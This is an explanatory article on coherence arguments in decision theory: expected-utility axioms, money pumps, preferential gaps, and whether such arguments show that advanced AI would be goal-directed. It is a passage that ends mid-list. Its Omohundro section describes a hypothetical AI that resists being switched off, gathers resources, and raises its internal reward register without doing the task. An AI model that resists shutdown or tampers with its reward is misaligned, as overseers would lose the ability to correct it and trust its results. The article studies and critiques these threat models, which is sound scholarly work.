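# Coherence arguments, goal-directed behaviour, and utilities over an agent's internal concepts

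## What a coherence argument is and what it is used to show

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. They claim that an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) will in some situations give up things it values and get nothing in return unless it maximises expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as though it had given every possible outcome a number, called the outcome's utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

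Economists and philosophers developed these arguments to work out what rational choice requires. Since 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have instead used them to try to predict how very capable AI systems would behave before anyone has built one. They argue that if such systems must maximise expected utility, they will pursue goals, and that most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Critics have disputed nearly every step of this reasoning.

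### Outcomes, lotteries and the four axioms

Suppose a program buys its owner one piece of fruit from a stall each morning. The possible *outcomes* are that the owner gets an apple, a pear or a quince. On some days the stall sells only sealed bags, each of which holds an apple with probability 0.7 or a quince with probability 0.3. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so a bag is a lottery. A guaranteed apple is also a lottery, with probability 1 on the apple. The program's *preferences* are its comparisons between lotteries. A ≽ B means that the program ranks A at least as high as B, and A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the program is indifferent between the two.

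A *state* is how the world is at one moment. For example, the stall is open and has apples, and the purse holds 30 pennies. A *history* is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions, from the first morning to the last. A *policy* is a rule that gives the program's action for every history it might face, including those that never happen. One policy is "buy an apple if there is one, otherwise a pear, and go to the supermarket if the stall has been shut two days running".

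In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundation of the modern theory with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the axioms as follows, where pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

1. **Completeness.** For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
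2. **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences line up the way heights do.
3. **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A good enough chance of the best option is worth some risk of the worst, and a bad enough chance is not.
4. **Independence.** If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p other than 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change which side the agent prefers.

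If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summing over the outcomes o of X.

Conversely, an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. The theorem links one property of preferences to another. It does not show that violating the axioms leads to lost money or bad trades, so a coherence argument has to establish that separately.

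### Building a utility function from choices

Let A be an apple, B a pear and C a quince, and let the program prefer A to B and B to C. The two ends of the scale are free to choose, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To place the pear, offer the program a certain pear or a sealed bag that holds an apple with probability p and otherwise a quince. By continuity it takes the bag when p is high enough and the pear when p is low enough. Suppose the switch comes at p = 0.7, where the program is indifferent. Then the pear has the same expected utility as that bag:

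u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can now use the three numbers to predict choices the program has never faced. Suppose bag X has an 80% chance of a pear and a 20% chance of a quince, and bag Y has an even chance of an apple or a quince. X has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and Y has 0.5, so the program should take X. Because the program is indifferent between a pear and a 70% chance of an apple, the axioms let us replace the pear in X with that chance, which makes X equivalent to a 56% chance of an apple and a 44% chance of a quince. That is better than Y's 50% chance of an apple. If the program took Y, its preferences would violate at least one axiom and no utility function would fit them.

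Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, points out that doubling all the numbers, or adding a million to each, leaves every choice the same. The construction also does not show that the program stores the number 0.7 anywhere. Bales distinguishes two readings of the claim that a system maximises expected utility. The stronger reading is that the system contains explicit utilities and probabilities and calculates with them. The weaker is that it behaves as if it did. He adopts the weaker reading because it is enough for predicting behaviour, and he treats preferences as dispositions to choose.

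### The simplest money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. In the standard example, the agent's preferences are circular. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose the household program has these preferences, starts with an apple and 30 pennies, and also prefers more pennies to fewer.

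A trader offers the program a quince for its apple plus a penny, then a pear for the quince plus a penny, then the original apple for the pear plus a penny. The program accepts each trade, which leaves it with the apple it started with and 27 of its 30 pennies. After ten such rounds it has no pennies left. Refusing every trade would have left it with the same fruit and more money, so it has followed a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. No utility function fits these preferences either, because u(apple) would have to be greater than u(pear), u(pear) greater than u(quince), and u(quince) greater than u(apple), which would make u(apple) greater than itself.

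The example assumes that each preference is strong enough to be worth a penny. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who doubts this should imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down. He adds that the penny can stand for time the agent could have spent on something else it wants. The more serious assumption is that the program takes each trade as if it were the last.

The simple money pump fails if the agent knows the later offers in advance and plans for them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works through a version in which only the final trade costs anything. The agent starts with an apple and can trade it for a quince, then the quince for a pear, then the pear and some money for the apple. It knows it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with the apple and less money. It prefers the quince to that outcome, so it makes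 the first trade, refuses the second, and ends up with the quince, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the trader ask for the money first. The trader first offers to end the trading and let the agent keep its apple for a penny. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a pear for the apple, and if it refuses that, a quince for the apple. The agent again reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take the quince, which it prefers to the apple. The second offer is therefore a choice between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. That makes the first offer a choice between a pear and an apple less a penny, and the agent prefers the apple by more than a penny. It therefore pays because it can predict its own later choices, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

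Circular preferences violate only one of the four axioms. To establish expected utility maximisation, a coherence argument must also show that violating any of the other three leads to a comparable loss.

### How the argument entered writing on AI

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on software that could improve itself, brought this reasoning to AI in 2007. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro knew that most AI systems of the time looked nothing like this, but he was describing what they would become, whatever their initial design.

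At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, Omohundro (2007) explained why he had not simply borrowed the economists' axioms. He said it is hard to argue that an AI which evolved in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms, and that a much stronger argument is that it will lose something if it does not. He therefore rebuilt the theory on what he called vulnerabilities, which are ways a system can use up space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work) with no benefit by its own standards. His example was someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles. This version of the money pump needs no trader, because the agent wastes petrol and time by acting on its own preferences.

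Omohundro used a contrast with evolution to argue that a self-improving system would remove its vulnerabilities. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Natural selection removes such weaknesses only if animals encounter them, and few birds have evolved around shiny bumpers. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would also look for and remove weaknesses in situations it has never met. In a talk the following March, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that the system has this incentive if the repair does not take too many resources.

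In the best-known version, "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. His example in the AGI-08 talk was a chess-playing robot. Once switched off, the robot wins no more games, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more resources, because they make almost any goal easier to reach.

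Omohundro began the same talk by defining an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal, so he did not try to derive goals from coherence. He used coherence to argue that a goal-seeking system with inconsistent preferences would become one with a consistent utility function, and the drives follow from what that function values. Dropping the opening definition and deriving the goals from coherence as well would be a more ambitious argument than his.

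In an essay for the online reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect an advanced AI to use probabilities and utilities, given that nobody has seen one. He answers largely with examples of small trades. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples for nothing, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that if no relative values for the fruit make sense of Alice's trades, then some other set of trades would have left her with more.

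For uncertain choices he turned to the Allais paradox, an experiment on gambling. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $5 million is 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.9, and the second requires it to be below 0.9. Together the two preferences violate independence, because the second choice is the first with the same 50% chance of nothing added to both options.

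Yudkowsky uses a switch to turn the violation into a loss. A coin toss decides whether the subject gets nothing or plays one of the first pair of gambles, and the switch determines which one. It starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the subject pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the toss goes well, the subject can again have a million for certain, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved money however the coin landed.

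He presented these cases as glimpses of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. In a footnote, he conceded that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem and called the examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He concluded that if a powerful machine does not visibly run in circles, probabilities and utilities are the obvious candidate for how it will look *to us*, at least approximately, even if a better mind could spot its mistakes.

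### The chain of premises

Bales credits Omohundro with first gesturing at an argument of this shape and Yudkowsky with developing it, and he notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than any short version. With the step to goals added, the chain looks like this:

1. Agents that do not maximise expected utility follow dominated strategies.
2. Advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
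3. So advanced agents will maximise expected utility.
4. Expected utility maximisers are goal-directed: they tend to bring about certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

If all of this holds, advanced agents will be goal-directed and may have the drives Omohundro describes. Line 3 follows from the first two only if they cover the same situations. A money pump shows that an agent would lose something in some possible situation, but an agent that never meets the trader won't lose the penny. So premise 2 has to mean that advanced agents would avoid such losses even in situations they may never face. The argument therefore depends heavily on Omohundro's picture of a system that searches itself for weaknesses in advance.

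Bales rejects premise 1 because he finds no argument that an agent violating continuity faces a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson concedes this gap but defends money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, though he is writing about what rationality requires, not what machines will do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also rejects premise 1, but his objection is to completeness. He argues that an agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Omohundro (2007) had defended completeness in a couple of sentences at a workshop that November, arguing that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and has to choose.

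Grace does not accept premise 2 as it stands. She thinks the prospect of loss puts some pressure on an agent to become coherent, but that this pressure may be too weak to matter. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejects premise 4 because any behaviour fits some utility function.

Shah's objection depends on what the utility function is defined over, which the fruit examples obscure. A utility function assigns numbers to things, and someone has to specify which things. At the market stall, they were pieces of fruit and pennies. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, defined utility over possible futures. Gustafsson's outcomes are descriptions of the world that capture everything the agent cares about. A machine has no direct access to futures or to the world as a whole, only to its inputs and a model of the world built from whatever concepts it has.

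The choice of what a utility function is about affects what the machine will do. Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of its wins in an internal register. He observed that if its utility is the number in the register, the easy way to score well is to raise the number without playing chess. He thought the problem disappears if the utility function is about games actually won. But then the robot needs a concept of winning a game, and concepts can change. At the November workshop he imagined a system that comes to think "green" was a poor concept and that it should have had blue-green and yellow-green instead. He said a truly rational system would foresee such revisions and already allow for them in its notion of what is good, though he doubted that anyone would achieve this in practice. That leaves open whether a real agent's utility function takes as its arguments states of the world, whole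 histories, or the agent's own concepts, which it may later revise.

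## Whether agents that violate the axioms must lose something they value

Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems" in support of premise 1, the claim that agents which do not maximise expected utility follow dominated strategies. Thornley (2023) reviewed these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* and concluded that none of them establishes the premise. Most are not about losses, and the others either concern only beliefs or apply only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

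### What the cited theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage's theorem derives them from the agent's preferences. For someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads, Savage's method gives rain a probability above one half. These two theorems and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are all representation theorems, and none of them involves trades, losses or dominated strategies.

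A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 and collect $1 either way. According to the Dutch book theorem, an agent is open to such a set of bets if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A companion result covers agents that revise their beliefs in a non-standard way when they learn something. Both results are about losses, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. An agent whose beliefs obey the rules of probability can still have preferences that no utility function fits. Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief behave like probabilities if they meet certain conditions, also concerns only belief.

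The complete class theorem comes closest to premise 1. Suppose someone must choose what to take on a walk before knowing the weather. An umbrella is worth 8 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, a heavy coat is worth 6 and 4, and going without either is worth 0 and 10. The umbrella dominates the coat because it is better in both kinds of weather. We can plot each option as a point, with its value in rain on one axis and its value in dry weather on the other, and include options that choose between the others by tossing a coin. The undominated options lie along the outer edge of the resulting shape. At any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side, and the slope of the line gives a probability of rain at which that option has the highest expected utility. The umbrella, for instance, is best whenever the chance of rain is above 5/13, or about 38%. The theorem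 generalises this result. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that are all above zero.

The drawing starts from utility numbers, however. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have such preferences. When a critic raised this point, Thornley showed where the proof fails for an agent with incomplete preferences. Without completeness, we cannot represent each outcome by a single number, so we cannot plot the points or draw the line that gives us the probabilities.

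Thornley traces the original mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley says Omohundro ignored completeness and therefore assumed that any system without circular preferences ranks every option. He also left out continuity. For uncertain choices, he relied on a simplified version of an argument by the economist Jerry Green. Green had assumed every axiom except independence and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

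Thornley accepts that the remaining arguments, money-pump arguments, exist, but they are not theorems, because they rest on deniable assumptions about how agents choose. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader called the title wrong and thought Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness, the axiom at the centre of most of the dispute.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

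Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it has to pick one of any two options it is offered, because it can pick arbitrarily. An arbitrary pick does not show that the agent is indifferent. It may instead have a *preferential gap*, which means that it ranks neither option at least as high as the other.

We can tell indifference from a preferential gap by improving one option slightly. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills will have no preference, but if we add an eleventh bill to one pot, they will take that one. They were indifferent, so any improvement, however small, settles the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may leave them just as undecided. If so, they have a preferential gap.

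No utility function can represent a gap like this. The person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so u(egg + $1) has to be greater than u(egg). But they have no preference between the album and either of these, so u(album) would have to equal both.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, by Gustafsson, uses the same test. He explains that if we relabelled all the indifferences of an agent with complete preferences as gaps, the agent would behave exactly as before and be no easier to exploit. A gap therefore makes a practical difference only if it persists when the options change slightly. Gustafsson also answers the objection that completeness requires too much of a finite mind. An agent with complete preferences needs only a method for ranking any two options when they come up, just as a pocket calculator has a method for adding numbers and does not store the sum of every pair.

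### The money pump for completeness

Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dollar (A). It prefers A to the egg alone (A−), and it has a preferential gap between the album (B) and each of A and A−. A trader offers the album for the egg and the dollar. If the agent accepts, the trader then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

The agent may accept the first offer and trade A for B, since it does not prefer A to B. It may then trade B for A−, since it does not prefer B to A− either. It would end up with the egg but not the dollar, when it could have kept both by refusing to trade. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this case in 1997.

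But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both offers. It could refuse the first and keep A, or accept the first, refuse the second and end up with B. It doesn't prefer any available outcome to A or to B. Gustafsson calls such a money pump *non-forcing*, and points out that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the trader may end up swapping an album for an egg and a dollar.

Thornley gives a policy that removes even the chance of a loss. An agent following it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. If the agent has traded A for B, it will refuse A−, because it turned down A and likes A− less. The policy works generally because being pumped means ending up with something worse than an option the agent passed up.

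Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its own preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices.

1. The agent turns down X and goes on. It would not do so if it liked both Y and Z less than X, because it could see that any result would be worse than taking X.
2. Suppose the policy now forbids Y. Then the agent likes Y less than X, and the policy tells it to take Z.
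3. This goes against its preferences only if it likes Z less than Y.
4. But if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then by transitivity it prefers X to Z. It therefore likes both Y and Z less than X, which step 1 ruled out.

The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers. An agent that does not know which offers are coming may still lose money, but then we can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

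### Gustafsson's forcing version

Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump that he thinks does force a loss. Suppose the agent now has the egg and two dollars. The trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps what it has.

| Offer | The agent ends up with, if it accepts | The agent expects, if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the egg and $1 | the egg alone, or the album and $1 |
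| 2 | the egg alone | the album and $1 |
| 3 | the album and $1 | the album alone, or the egg and $2 |
| 4 | the album alone | the egg and $2 |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4 it has a gap between the album and the egg with $2, so it might take either. Accepting offer 3 gives it the album and a dollar. If it refuses, it may end up with the album alone, which is worse, and it cannot end up with anything it prefers, so Gustafsson concludes that it should accept. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and it might again choose either. Accepting offer 1 gives it the egg and a dollar. Refusing might lead to the egg alone and could not lead to anything it prefers, so it accepts, and pays a dollar to keep an egg that it could have kept for free.

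This depends on a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not go on to a later choice that includes a slightly worse version of what it can have now and nothing it prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson derives the principle from the two-offer case. Accepting both offers is irrational, so one of the two acceptances must be irrational. He argues that it must be the first, because by the second offer the egg with its dollar is gone, and a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Whether a choice is rational now also cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so accepting the first offer is irrational even if the agent then refuses the second.

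One objection is that the principle treats a preferential gap as a tie, even though small differences that would break a tie do not settle a gap. If I have such a gap between apples and bananas, it would be odd to insist on a banana now because waiting would bring either an apple or, with some tiny probability, a slightly worse banana.

Thornley's policy blocks the argument at another point. An agent with the policy will not accept the egg alone after refusing the egg and $1, or the album alone after refusing the album and $1. It ends up with either the egg and $2 or the album and $1, and it has turned down nothing better than either. The policy requires the agent's earlier refusals to affect its later choices, but Gustafsson assumes that only the remaining options matter. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as the critical one, because it still applies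 to agents that plan ahead and know every trade in advance.

Gustafsson had considered a very similar approach, which he calls the Conservative Approach, before Thornley proposed his. An agent that follows it sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson agrees that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he sees nothing irrational about deviating. Once the album with its dollar is no longer available, it is a sunk cost, and the agent does not prefer the egg to the album alone.

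That may be a good reply about rationality, but it does not support premise 1, which is about whether agents with incomplete preferences lose things they value. An agent that follows Thornley's policy loses nothing it values in these trades, whether or not rationality requires the policy. Following the policy involves remembering which offers one has refused, which an advanced machine could easily do. To defend premise 1 with this money pump, one would have to explain why such a machine would not adopt the policy.

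### The other axioms without completeness

Several of Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Without completeness, his argument against circular preferences still applies, but it doesn't establish transitivity, because preferences can be intransitive without being circular. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) makes the same point about the classic money pump.

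Gustafsson's example is someone who drinks coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so they are indifferent within each pair. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no circle of strict preferences. To get a circle, Gustafsson has them compare three gambles on which of three events will happen.

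| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Gamble 1 is as good as gamble 2 in the first two events and better in the last, so the drinker should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, they should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences are circular, and a trader can exploit them.

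The construction works only if the drinker is indifferent in the events that do not separate the gambles. It produces no circle if they prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. A commenter on Thornley's essay proposed a direct money pump for that case, in which the agent first chooses between A and C. Because of the gap, it will sometimes take C, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, which it could have had for free. Thornley answered that an agent which foresees the later trades knows that C leads to A minus two pence, so it is choosing between A and A minus two pence, and will take A.

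An agent that violates independence can lose money in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, but prefers a coin toss between a pear and a quince to a coin toss between an apple and a quince. It holds a ticket for the pear-or-quince toss. A trader offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses and the coin gives it a pear, the trader will offer to swap the pear for an apple. The agent knows it would accept the swap, so refusing to pay would turn its ticket into one for the apple-or-quince toss. It likes that ticket less, by more than a penny, so it pays. It could have refused every offer and kept both its original ticket and the penny.

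This argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* does not assume completeness, and neither does Gustafsson's argument against the typical Allais preferences. But the first argument shows only that the agent must not reverse its preference when we mix the same third option into both sides. The independence axiom requires the agent to keep its preference. An agent that prefers apples to pears but has a preferential gap between the two tickets violates the axiom and escapes the money pump. Gustafsson uses completeness to rule that agent out.

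For continuity, he has only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", even when he assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. Agents who violate continuity in such ways will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk, however small the risk. Paying a hundred dollars to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of death may be fanatical, but the agent does get a lower risk of death in return. This supports Bales's objection that violating continuity does not guarantee a loss.

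Money-pump arguments have become stronger for agents with complete preferences. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) considers agents who care how good their evidence is. Such an agent might prefer a medical procedure with a well-established 50% success rate to either of two untried procedures, even after learning that exactly one of the untried ones would work.

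Suppose the agent can bet on a fair coin or on a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. It prefers a ticket that pays on heads to one that pays on red, and a ticket that pays on tails to one that pays on black. Now suppose it will learn whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the heads and red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so the agent will be indifferent between them. If they do not match, the red ticket pays exactly when the tails ticket does, and the black ticket exactly when the heads ticket does. Completeness guarantees that, on learning this, the agent will like the tails ticket at least as much as the heads ticket, or the reverse.

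If the agent will like the tails ticket at least as much as the heads ticket, it will also like the red ticket at least as much as heads. So it prefers heads to red today, but knows that it won't tomorrow, whatever it learns. In the other case, the same happens with the tails and black tickets.

A trader can exploit this. Suppose the agent holds a heads ticket on which it owes a cent. It can pay another cent to stop trading now. Otherwise it will learn whether the results match, and the trader will then offer to swap its ticket for a red one with nothing owing. The agent knows it would accept the red ticket in either case, but for now it prefers heads to red by more than two cents, so it pays to stop. It could have refused both offers and kept its heads ticket with only one cent owing.

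Elga and Gustafsson assume less about the agent than earlier arguments did. They do not require it to expect that it would choose rationally after choosing irrationally, an assumption that critics of backward reasoning had found implausible. But they do assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. For incomplete preferences, they refer readers to Gustafsson's work, including a forthcoming paper on completeness. They also acknowledge in a footnote that anyone who treats vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of irrationality still has to show that suitable preferences of some other kind are not vulnerable.

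### Whether agents gain by completing their preferences

In the comments on Thornley's essay, one critic offered to supply the missing coherence theorem. The critic argued that a simple money pump exploits agents with circular preferences, and that an agent with a gap in its preferences will not object to a swap in either direction, so a trader can use the gap to complete a circle. The critic then added the complete class theorem to get a theorem that links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. Thornley replied that the first step rules out only circular preferences, which is weaker than requiring transitivity, and that his policy defeats the second step.

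The critic objected that a rock is never dominated either, since it has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not maximise expected utility and is still not dominated. Another commenter suggested an agent that wants more apples and more bananas but has no rate of exchange between them. It accepts any trade that gives it more of one and no less of the other, and follows Thornley's policy in all other cases. The commenter asked what advantage an expected utility maximiser would have over this agent.

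Thornley concedes that someone who tries to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it very well, could well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. He disputes the claim that money-pump arguments make it likely that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences will later turn into one.

The fruit agent does have a reason to change, though. Suppose a coin toss decides which trade it will face tomorrow. On heads it can give up 1 banana for 10 apples, and on tails it can give up 1 apple for 10 bananas. With no rate of exchange, it may refuse both trades, and Thornley's policy permits this. If it commits itself to accepting both, it can expect on average to gain

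0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 apples, and likewise 4.5 bananas.

If the agent values each fruit by the number it expects on average, accepting both trades is better for both fruits. It can get this gain only if it decides in advance how to resolve the gaps in its preferences.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that we can think of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. One member of the fruit agent's committee wants apples and another wants bananas. Wentworth saw nothing inherently wrong with such an agent. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members have a reason to make bargains like the one above, and that these bargains push the committee towards complete preferences.

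If we plot every plan the fruit agent could follow, with average apples on one axis and average bananas on the other, the undominated plans lie along the outer edge, as in the umbrella example. The slope of the line touching the edge at each undominated plan is a rate of exchange between the fruits. An agent that follows one of these plans acts, for as long as the plan lasts, as though it were maximising a weighted sum of apples and bananas. Thornley's policy does not remove this pressure towards expected utility, but the pressure applies only to an agent that faces uncertain trades and can bind itself to a plan. The agent's preferences also do not determine which rate of exchange it will settle on. In 2023, Sami Petersen proposed a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. He argued that agents following it avoid dominated strategies without in effect completing their preferences.

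Some readers think the distinction between a gap and a preference makes no difference. They argue that decision theory treats an agent as a black box, and that an agent with Thornley's policy looks from the outside as if it had complete preferences. This is true for a single run of choices among outcomes that are certain. The agent always ends up with something no worse than anything it turned down, so an observer can find a utility function that ranks what it ends up with at the top. If the agent also resolves each gap the same way every time, for example by always taking the album over the egg with or without a dollar, then nobody could distinguish it from an agent that prefers the album.

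But an agent need not resolve its gaps the same way every time. On Monday it may trade the egg and a dollar for the album, and on Tuesday, starting afresh, it may trade the album for the egg alone. A utility function over these items would have to rank the album at least as high as the egg with a dollar, and the egg alone at least as high as the album, which is impossible if the agent likes dollars. One utility function can cover both days only if it is defined over more than what the agent ends up holding, such as the whole history of what it was offered and what it refused.

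## Whether every behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if every advanced agent behaved as though it maximised expected utility (premise 1), we would still need premise 4, that expected utility maximisers are goal-directed, to conclude that these agents pursue goals. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that this step fails because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser, so we cannot tell whether an agent has goals just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

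### Shah's construction

Take any policy. Let h be the history of observations and actions so far, and let a be the agent's next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of its points over all steps. Following the policy earns one point at every step, and no policy can earn more, so the policy maximises U.

For example, consider a machine with a left button (L) and a right button (R), and an agent that presses one of them at each of three steps. Nothing else happens, so a history is just the list of earlier presses. The agent might have to choose after any of seven histories. Suppose we fill in its policy by tossing a coin for each one:

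| History so far | none | L | R | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next press | L | R | L | L | R | R | L |

The table scores all eight sequences of presses. The last column uses a stricter rule, under which the agent earns nothing more once it departs from the policy.

| Presses | Points at each step | Total | Total under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, R | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
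| L, R, L | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L, L, L | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L, L, R | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R, L, R | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R, L, L | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R, L | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R, R | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy leads to L, R, R, which has the highest total. This machine has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the same method gives a utility function for each.

Shah credited the construction to an earlier paper, and one of its authors explained in the comments why the stricter rule is sometimes necessary. Suppose the policy presses L at the first step, which switches the machine off and ends the run with one point. An agent that presses R first loses that point, but it can follow the policy for the next two steps and earn two. Disobeying therefore scores higher under the simple rule but earns nothing under the stricter one. Shah replied that he had been assuming runs that never end,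 for which either rule works.

Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's axioms are about lotteries, so the theorem rules out less behaviour than it seemed to. If the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which we can satisfy by ranking the history the agent chose above those it did not. Shah added in the comments that an argument for danger from AI ought to work just as well in a world without chance, where the AI can predict everything. In that world, the argument would have to show that transitive preferences lead to catastrophe.

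Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise expected utility but do not seem to have goals: the twitching robot, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. There is no particular way to exploit these agents, and it is hard to see what exploiting them would mean.

Shah argues that such agents could still be intelligent, because an agent could in principle predict the world very accurately, and know how to bring about different outcomes, without ever acting on that knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build one, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from the axioms.

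His argument also limits the common worry that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Such functions are a small, special class, and they already describe agents with goals.

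### Whole histories and final holdings

The household program with circular preferences gives away three pennies in each round of trades. If its utility function can range over whole histories, we can describe this as exactly what it wants. Suppose it values holding a quince after the first offer, a pear after the second and an apple after the third, and each of these is worth two pennies to it. It starts with an apple and 30 pennies, so its total utility, in pennies, is:

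- 2 + 30 = 32 if it refuses every trade
- 2 + 29 = 31 if it makes only the first trade
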